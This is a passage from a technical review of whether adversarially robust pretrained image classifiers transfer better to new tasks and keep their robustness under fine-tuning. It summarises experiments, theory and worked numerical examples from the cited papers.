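| All | 95.3% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 95.9% |

The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, MNIST, clothing images and handwritten Japanese characters. The robust network scored higher on all six datasets at every training set size, except on clothing with 25,600 images, where it was 0.2 points behind. With few images, its lead was largest on house numbers and Japanese characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. Utrera and colleagues averaged the results for the smallest subsets over 20 random draws, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger leads.

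They also report that robust networks learn faster, citing the fact that these networks were more accurate on all six datasets after 11 and 21 passes through the training images. Faster learning would matter to a developer with limited computing time. But the robust networks also finished more accurate, so their early lead doesn't show that they approached their final accuracy sooner.

All six datasets contain images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, the sizes at which Salman and colleagues found large budgets most useful. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a budget of 3 would help with a few hundred detailed photographs. With the full set of house numbers, training a network from scratch gave 96.5%, slightly more than either pretrained network, though this also meant training every layer.

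The kind of budget matters too. A network trained with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any single input value did worse than the ordinary network on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. Ali Shafahi and other researchers had also found lower accuracy on both datasets with a robust network trained under a similar kind of limit.

### Why robust features might help

Salman and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from earlier work led by Logan Engstrom that adversarial training may make a network's features more like the ones people use, because it makes the network ignore changes that people also ignore. Such features should apply to many tasks, whereas some non-robust features may predict labels only in the original dataset.

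Utrera and colleagues looked for evidence that robust networks learn human-like features. They trained a robust network and an ordinary one on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, then used influence functions to estimate which training images most affected each prediction. The most influential image had the same label as the test image 79% of the time for the robust network and 55% for the ordinary one, although their accuracies differed by only about 4 points. The robust network evidently relies more on examples of the right class. But it could group images by class using features that no person would recognise, so this is only indirect evidence.

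Robust features are also easier to invert. An image rebuilt from them looks roughly like the original, while one rebuilt from an ordinary network's features usually doesn't. Retaining more of an image's visible content might help with a new task, because a new final layer can use only the information in the features. Neither team varied invertibility separately from robustness, though, so the effect of invertibility alone is unknown.

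A third possibility is that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Utrera and colleagues tested networks on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that replaces the original textures with those of paintings. The robust network scored 20.1% without further training, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary one. After fine-tuning, they scored 64.2% and 36.1%.

But reduced reliance on texture doesn't seem to be enough. Salman and colleagues also pretrained networks on Stylized ImageNet, which discourages the use of texture without any attacks. Adversarially trained networks were better starting points than these networks on every dataset in the comparison.

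### Regularisation instead of robustness

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, attribute the benefit to regularisation rather than robustness. Regularisation means restricting the functions a network can learn, for example by penalising large weights. Adversarial training is one way to do this, and others might work as well without making a network robust.

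They first construct an example in which robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer. All inputs lie on a thin surface within the input space, while perturbations can move them off it. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always 0 in both the old task and the new one. The functions

x₁ and x₁ + 1000x₂

then give the same outputs on both tasks, so they transfer equally well. But changing x₂ by 0.001 changes the second function's output by 1 and leaves the first unchanged. The example proves that the two properties can come apart, but not that they do so in trained networks.

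Xu and colleagues then compare the loss on the new task with the loss on the original one. They call the difference the relative transferability loss, and prove a limit on it:

loss on new task − loss on original task ≤ largest gap for any feature extractor in the set.

A feature extractor is the network without its final layer, and the set contains every extractor that the training method could produce. For each extractor, the gap is the difference between the lowest losses that a new final layer can reach on the two tasks. The trained extractor is in the set, so its gap can't exceed the largest gap in the set, which is the limit. If the set has three extractors with gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the limit is 0.8. If regularisation excludes the last one, the limit falls to 0.3.

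Stronger regularisation can therefore never raise this limit, but it can make a model worse. Suppose the correct output is always 4 in the original task and 3 in the new one. An unrestricted model outputs 4, so its loss is 0 on the original task and 1 on the new one, a difference of 1. A model restricted to outputs of at most 1 has losses of 3 and 2, a difference of −1. The restricted model has better relative transfer but is worse on both tasks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that good results on a new task require a small loss on the original task as well as a small difference between the two losses.

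Xu and colleagues prove that adversarial training shrinks the set of possible feature extractors, but only for cases where it is equivalent to penalising steep changes in the output. That equivalence requires every allowed perturbation to stay within one linear piece of a ReLU network. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that real attacks can cross many pieces, although Xu and colleagues cite evidence that the equivalence holds approximately over larger distances.

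### Do experiments separate the two accounts?

Xu and colleagues tested their theory by training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and reusing it on CIFAR-10, and by training another on CIFAR-10 and reusing it on house numbers. They froze the features both times. In one test, they forced the original final layer to have large weights, which makes the feature extractor's outputs smaller. Relative transfer improved as robust accuracy fell, with a correlation of about −0.9.

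Their main score subtracts accuracy on the original task from accuracy on the new one, so, as with the relative loss, a method can score well by making the network worse at its original task. Their results for accuracy on the new task alone are better evidence. Most of the regularisation methods and image changes they tried could raise this accuracy above the ordinary network's, and some did better than adversarial training, but a strong penalty on steepness lowered it.

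At least some of the gain therefore doesn't require robustness. As further evidence, Utrera and colleagues pretrained a network on images with Gaussian noise, limited to the same length of 3 as their attacks. Noise of this length changes each value by only about two brightness steps, and training on random noise usually adds little resistance to attacks, but the network was still a better starting point than the ordinary one. Adversarial training helped more, even with a single attack step per image. This could be because robustness matters or because adversarial training regularises more strongly.

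To separate the accounts, researchers would need to compare networks with similar accuracy on the original task and equally strong regularisation but different robust accuracy. If the more robust networks still did better across many new tasks, robustness would have an effect of its own. But there is no common scale for the strength of different kinds of regularisation, and neither team compared networks in this way. Xu and colleagues also used only two pairs of datasets, and the new task in both pairs used small images.

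Image resolution may explain part of the result without either account. Xu and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photos they had blurred, or shrunk and then enlarged. Relative transfer to CIFAR-10 improved while robustness decreased. A network that learns to do without fine detail should transfer better to CIFAR-10, whether it learns this from attacks or from blurred photos. This would explain the large gains on CIFAR-10 and the losses on sharp photographs, but not why a few detailed datasets benefited from small budgets.

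### Evidence from newer pretrained models

It is uncertain whether the 2020 result holds for current pretrained models. Three recent papers are relevant, but none repeats the comparison of robust and ordinary versions of the same network across a wide range of new classification tasks.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) comes closest. It fine-tuned ordinary and robust versions of CLIP on people's judgements of which of two images looks more like a third. Accuracy on unaltered images was similar, though the versions made robust by a method called FARE were slightly but consistently more accurate. This task may favour robust models because it directly measures agreement with human vision. A similar gain on bird species or medical scans would support the 2020 result more strongly.

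*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) builds classifiers on the features of diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Without adversarial training, these classifiers resisted attacks better than a standard vision transformer, but their clean accuracy was 71% to 82%, compared with 97.9% for the transformer. The two kinds of network differ in much more than robustness, so the accuracy gap can't be attributed to robustness alone.

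Adversarial training on a narrow dataset may also make a general model less useful elsewhere. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) used one CLIP model as a teacher to make another more robust. When the teacher had first been adversarially fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the second model became more accurate on that dataset but did much worse on several others. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Salman and colleagues trained their robust networks on all of ImageNet, so their experiments didn't test this risk.

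## Does robustness survive fine-tuning?

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove nearly all of a network's resistance to attacks, even if the network was adversarially trained beforehand. Developers can keep some of that resistance by freezing the network's feature layers, and can usually add more by fine-tuning on worst-case perturbed inputs. Resistance here means accuracy on the new task when the inputs are attacked. Robust pretraining can also improve accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but that is a separate measure.

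The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a perturbation within the budget can move an image's features by at most 0.5, and the difference between the weight vectors of the two leading classes has length 2. The gap between their scores, called the margin, can then shrink by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, so an image with a margin of 3 is safe. If developers freeze the features and train a new final layer, perturbations still can't move that image's features by more than 0.5. But its margin may be smaller on the new task, and if the margin is 0.8, the predicted class could change.

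Fine-tuning every weight can also raise the 0.5. The ordinary loss depends only on predictions for clean images, so it doesn't penalise changes that let perturbations move the features further. Such changes may lower the loss, because non-robust features can help predict the new labels.

### Keeping the features frozen

To find which part of a network makes it robust, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, divided an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network into 17 blocks, reset the last few, and retrained those on clean CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy didn't fall when they retrained only the last layers, but it dropped suddenly as they reset and retrained more blocks. Resetting the blocks erased what the network had learned there from adversarial training, and retraining on clean images didn't restore it.

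They then froze all the features and trained a new final layer on clean images from another task. The table compares ordinary and robust source networks. With an ordinary source, robust accuracy was never above 0.05%.

| Original task and new task | Attack budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary source | Clean accuracy, robust source | Robust accuracy, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.1% | 72.1% | 17.7% |
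| Half the CIFAR-100 classes to the other half | 8/255 | 71.4% | 58.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.7% | 41.6% | 11.6% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.5% | 88.3% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.8% | 68.9% | 15.2% |

Some robustness therefore carries over without any attacks during the new training, but much of it is lost. Shafahi and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 model kept most of the ImageNet network's robust accuracy of about 27%. But that network's clean accuracy was only 59%, so about 46% of its correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with 26% for the CIFAR-10 model. When they adversarially trained a network of the same design on CIFAR-10 itself, it reached a robust accuracy of 53.1%.

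Frozen robust features are most useful when labelled images are scarce. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, they gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning (fine-tuning on worst-case perturbed inputs). With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy but took about three times as much computation.

Gradient masking distorted one of the results. Adding five layers on top of ordinary ImageNet features raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 0% to 6.6%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which avoids a numerical problem with very confident predictions, brought it back to 0%. A network built on robust features stayed robust under the same attack.

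### Penalising changes to the features

Freezing the features limits how well a network can adapt. Shafahi and colleagues also fine-tuned every weight while discouraging the features from changing, using the loss

loss on the new task + λ × (distance between the new and the original features).

This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to match another's outputs. The table shows its effect on a robust CIFAR-100 network moved to CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255.

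| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen features | 72.1% | 17.7% |

Fine-tuning with almost no penalty removed nearly all the robustness. A penalty weight of λ = 0.005 preserved as much robustness as freezing the features did, and gave 7 points higher clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was still about 10 points lower than with almost no penalty.

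The penalty compares features only on clean images, so it protects robustness indirectly. Two networks can have the same features for every clean image and still respond differently to perturbations. For example, the functions x₁ and x₁ + 1000x₂ are equal on data where x₂ is always 0, but a small change in x₂ greatly changes the second and leaves the first the same. The method probably works because fine-tuning starts from the robust network and, with the penalty, changes it little.

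### The starting point of the final layer

If developers can use adversarial fine-tuning, they might not need a robust pretrained model. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six fine-tuning methods. One updates every weight, one updates only the final layer, and the other four update the final layer and a small set of other parameters.

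Adversarially training only the final layer of an ordinary pretrained model gave less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects. None of the five methods that leave most weights frozen reached 20% on Caltech-256. Starting from CLIP, which was trained on far more images, didn't help, but starting from a robust ImageNet model improved robust accuracy in every case.

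Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the same robust models with and without attacks to measure how much of the final robustness came from pretraining. For a Swin network (a type of vision transformer) on Caltech-256, adversarial fine-tuning accounted for 99% of the robust accuracy when they updated every weight, but only 13% when they trained just the final layer, with the rest coming from pretraining.

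A randomly initialised final layer may cause some of the loss of robustness, because its errors early in fine-tuning change the features beneath it. Hua and colleagues therefore adversarially trained the final layer with the features frozen before fine-tuning all the weights. The table gives the accuracy of Swin networks on clean inputs and under a ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Final layer only | Every weight, random final layer | Every weight, final layer trained first |
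|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2% / 37.3% | 93.0% / 59.1% | 94.2% / 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% / 25.5% | 74.4% / 35.6% | 76.3% / 37.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 81.8% / 54.5% | 77.4% / 49.1% | 83.8% / 55.4% |
| Birds | 69.9% / 24.6% | 70.8% / 31.6% | 74.3% / 32.0% |
| Dogs | 91.6% / 45.5% | 65.9% / 24.8% | 91.6% / 45.6% |

Training the final layer before fine-tuning the other weights raised average robust accuracy from 40.0% to 46.3%, but most of that gain came from the dog dataset. The average gain on the other four datasets was 2.6 points. On the dog dataset, training only the final layer did just as well. The dog photographs come from ImageNet, the pretraining dataset, so the features already suited the task.

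Developers can use ordinary training to get an idea of whether adversarially training only the final layer will be enough. On tasks where ordinary training of the final layer compared well with ordinary fine-tuning of every weight in clean accuracy, adversarial training of the final layer also tended to compare well with adversarial fine-tuning of every weight in robustness. The correlation was about 0.9 across 51 models.

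Inherited robustness also depends on the perturbation budget used in pretraining, which was 4/255 here. Under AutoAttack with that budget, training only the final layer gave 73.5% robust accuracy on dogs, more than any other method with a random final layer. At 8/255, it gave 30.9%, less than most of those methods. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.5% under the ten-step attack, so the figures in the table are probably too high.

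### Starting from an ordinary model

Most public pretrained models aren't robust, so developers often have to add robustness during fine-tuning. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that this can prevent a model from learning the new task. They adversarially fine-tuned six non-robust models on five datasets for 50 epochs. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, a Swin network reached only 7.7% accuracy on unaltered images of 100 types of aircraft.

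Adversarial attacks during fine-tuning delayed learning. Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy from the first epoch, but with a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy passed 5% only around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on cars, and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

A possible reason is that, early in training, a network can get its lowest loss under attack by ignoring the image. A network that gives all 100 aircraft types the same probability has a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, with or without an attack. If an attack can push the loss above 4.6 whenever the prediction depends on the image, training favours predictions that don't depend on it. In one run on cars, the clean loss and the loss under attack stayed nearly equal for about 20 epochs, as we would expect if the network were ignoring the image.

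Ngnawé and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary fine-tuning and add the attacks gradually. The budget is zero until epoch 12, reaches its target at epoch 37 and then stays there. In between, it is

target budget × (epoch − 12)/25.

With a target of 8/255, the budget at epoch 22 is 3.2/255. The table compares this schedule with a fixed budget of 4/255 for the Swin network.

| Dataset | Clean, fixed budget | Robust, fixed budget | Clean, gradual budget | Robust, gradual budget |
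|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Cars | 60.2% | 29.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
| Birds | 72.3% | 41.9% | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| Dogs | 61.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 24.3% |

The schedule always raised clean accuracy. It greatly raised robust accuracy where the fixed budget had worked badly, and slightly lowered it elsewhere. Across all six models, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy than the schedule in 9 of 30 cases at 4/255, but in very few at 8/255. Introducing the full budget all at once after a period of ordinary fine-tuning didn't work as well, because accuracy often collapsed and never recovered.

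Raising the budget gradually doesn't always make up for a lack of robust pretraining. On cars, an ordinarily pretrained ResNet-50 reached 70.0% clean and 19.3% robust accuracy with a gradual budget, while a robustly pretrained one reached 72.1% and 45.8% with a fixed budget. But a CLIP-pretrained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, reached 74.1% robust accuracy on cars with a gradual budget, compared with 68.4% for a robustly pretrained ImageNet version fine-tuned with a fixed budget. Hua and colleagues' finding that CLIP doesn't help may therefore depend on using the full budget from the start.

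### Choosing a model and a method

The best pretrained model depends on how much fine-tuning the developer can do. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared three ways of fine-tuning its 40 pretrained models: updating all the weights for 50 epochs, updating all the weights for 5 epochs, and updating only the final layer for 50 epochs.

Robust pretrained models took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only 5 epochs or was limited to the final layer. When all weights were fine-tuned for 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt with ordinary pretraining, fine-tuned with TRADES, ranked first, and the best robust pretrained model ranked ninth. The ConvNeXt's average accuracy over all datasets and tests was 66%, compared with about 41% for the best model after 5 epochs and 43% for the best model with only the final layer trained.

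This doesn't show that ordinary pretraining is better in itself, because only five of the 40 models were robust, and all five were pretrained on standard ImageNet, while the winner was pretrained on a much larger version. The strong results for ordinary models also seem to conflict with the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues found. The loss function may explain part of the difference, because TRADES directly rewards accuracy on clean images, which helps a network learn the task from the start. The training settings, which were tuned separately for each model, may also contribute.

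Another comparison of fine-tuned models provides much weaker evidence. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three ordinary ImageNet networks on four datasets and tested them with perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. Their ResNet-50 had 92.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23% to 49% under projected gradient descent attacks. Its accuracy with random noise never exceeded 51%, even though noise of 0.001 is only about a quarter of a brightness step and should have almost no effect. Something other than the perturbations probably lowered the results. The networks also weren't robust before fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning preserves robustness.

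### One defence for several tasks

Repeating adversarial fine-tuning for every task is expensive. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, tried to do it once and reuse the result. An encoder is a pretrained network that supplies features to other models. Their defence combines two public encoders, which they fine-tune adversarially, with a third that they train only on clean images. Each has its own classifier, and more confident classifiers get more weight in the final answer. If m is a classifier's highest class probability, its weight is proportional to

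m × exp(3 × (m − 0.5)).

A classifier with 90% confidence gets about six times the weight of one with 50%. The idea is that the encoder trained on clean images will be more confident about clean inputs, and the other two about attacked ones.

Lei and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on CIFAR-10 and then tested them on other tasks, using attacks made without knowledge of those tasks. On traffic signs, average accuracy across 11 types of encoder rose from 79.2% to 83.3% on clean images and from 17.2% to 55.0% on attacked ones. On house numbers, it rose from 66.4% to 77.1% on clean images and from 13.1% to 59.5% on attacked ones.

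The defence uses three encoders and the baseline uses one, which helps explain why clean accuracy didn't fall. In a test on animal photographs, combining encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%. The full defence raised it to 74.7%, so the combination alone accounted for about 60% of the gain. The attackers in these tests knew only how one public encoder had been trained. An attacker who knew the whole system could look for perturbations that make one classifier confidently wrong, and the weighting formula would then give that classifier more weight.

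### Fine-tuning and domain shift

Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's accuracy in other domains, even without an attack. Hua and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ananya Kumar and others that attributes this loss of accuracy to distorted features.

Suppose the correct output in every domain is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained model already computes this sum as a feature. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0. If developers freeze the feature and train only the final weight that multiplies it, starting from 0, the weight rises to 1 and the model is correct in every domain.

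If they train all the weights together in small steps, the final weight rises to only 0.79, because the weight on x₁ inside the feature also rises, to 1.27. The product of the two is about 1, so the model fits the fine-tuning data perfectly. But the weight on x₂ inside the feature stays at 1, because x₂ is always 0 in those data. In a domain where x₂ isn't 0, the model gives it only 79% of the weight it should.

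Training the final layer first avoids this distortion. By the time the other weights can change, the final weight is already 1 and the loss is 0, so further training leaves them where they are. Kumar and colleagues recommended this order for domain shift, and Hua and colleagues later used a similar order to defend against attacks.

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2022, averaging each weight's values from before and after fine-tuning. They worked with models such as CLIP, which can classify images for a new task without fine-tuning. The averaged models were more accurate on shifted data than the fine-tuned ones and kept most or all of the gain on the fine-tuning task. Averaging adds no computation when the model makes predictions.

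For example, suppose a model computes a score by adding up weighted evidence from an object's outline and its background, and a positive score is correct. After pretraining, the outline has a weight of 1 and the background has a weight of 0. Fine-tuning leaves the outline's weight at 1 but raises the background's to 2, because backgrounds are informative in the new data.

| Image | Outline | Background | Pretrained score | Fine-tuned score | Averaged score |
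|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the fine-tuning domain | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| From a new domain | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Only the averaged weights, 1 and 1, give the right answer for both images. In a network with several layers, averaging the weights isn't the same as averaging the scores, so weight averaging can fail if fine-tuning has moved the weights too far.

### Learning a task without changing the weights

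In-context learning adapts a transformer to a new task without changing its weights, so it avoids the loss of robustness that fine-tuning can cause. The transformer receives a few labelled examples as part of its input and uses them to classify a new case. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that robustness can carry over to new tasks this way in a simplified setting.

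Each task has two classes with normally distributed features and opposite means. All tasks share the same means and variances, but each applies its own random rotation to the features, so a model has to infer the relevant directions from the examples. The attacker changes only the new case, not the examples, and the change has a limited Euclidean length. This limit must be less than the length of the mean vector, or the attacker could cancel the difference between the classes.

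If the attacker can move an input by a distance b, the most robust rule gives each independent feature a weight of

mean/(variance + τ),

where τ depends on b. The earlier example had a strong pattern with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and a faint one with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0004. Without attacks, τ is 0 and the weights are 4 and 250. With a b of about 0.51, τ is 0.25 and the weights become 2 and 0.4, so the rule no longer depends mainly on the faint pattern.

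Kumano shows that a single transformer with fixed weights can approach this rule on every task in the family. With N examples, its robust error exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant divided by N, with high probability. The transformer needs enough layers to represent the rule. For independent features with nonzero means, that is one layer for each distinct variance, so the two patterns would need two layers.

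That result shows suitable weights exist. Kumano also reports that adversarial pretraining on enough tasks finds such weights, while ordinary pretraining can't, even with unlimited data. But the robust model may be less accurate on clean inputs and needs more examples than an ordinary model to come equally close to its own lowest possible error.

The proof covers transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. The new tasks are also very similar to the old ones. Their means and variances stay the same, so adversarial pretraining can build the right τ into the weights. A hospital that switches from detecting pneumonia to detecting rib fractures changes much more than the directions of the features, so the theorem doesn't show that robustness would survive that change.
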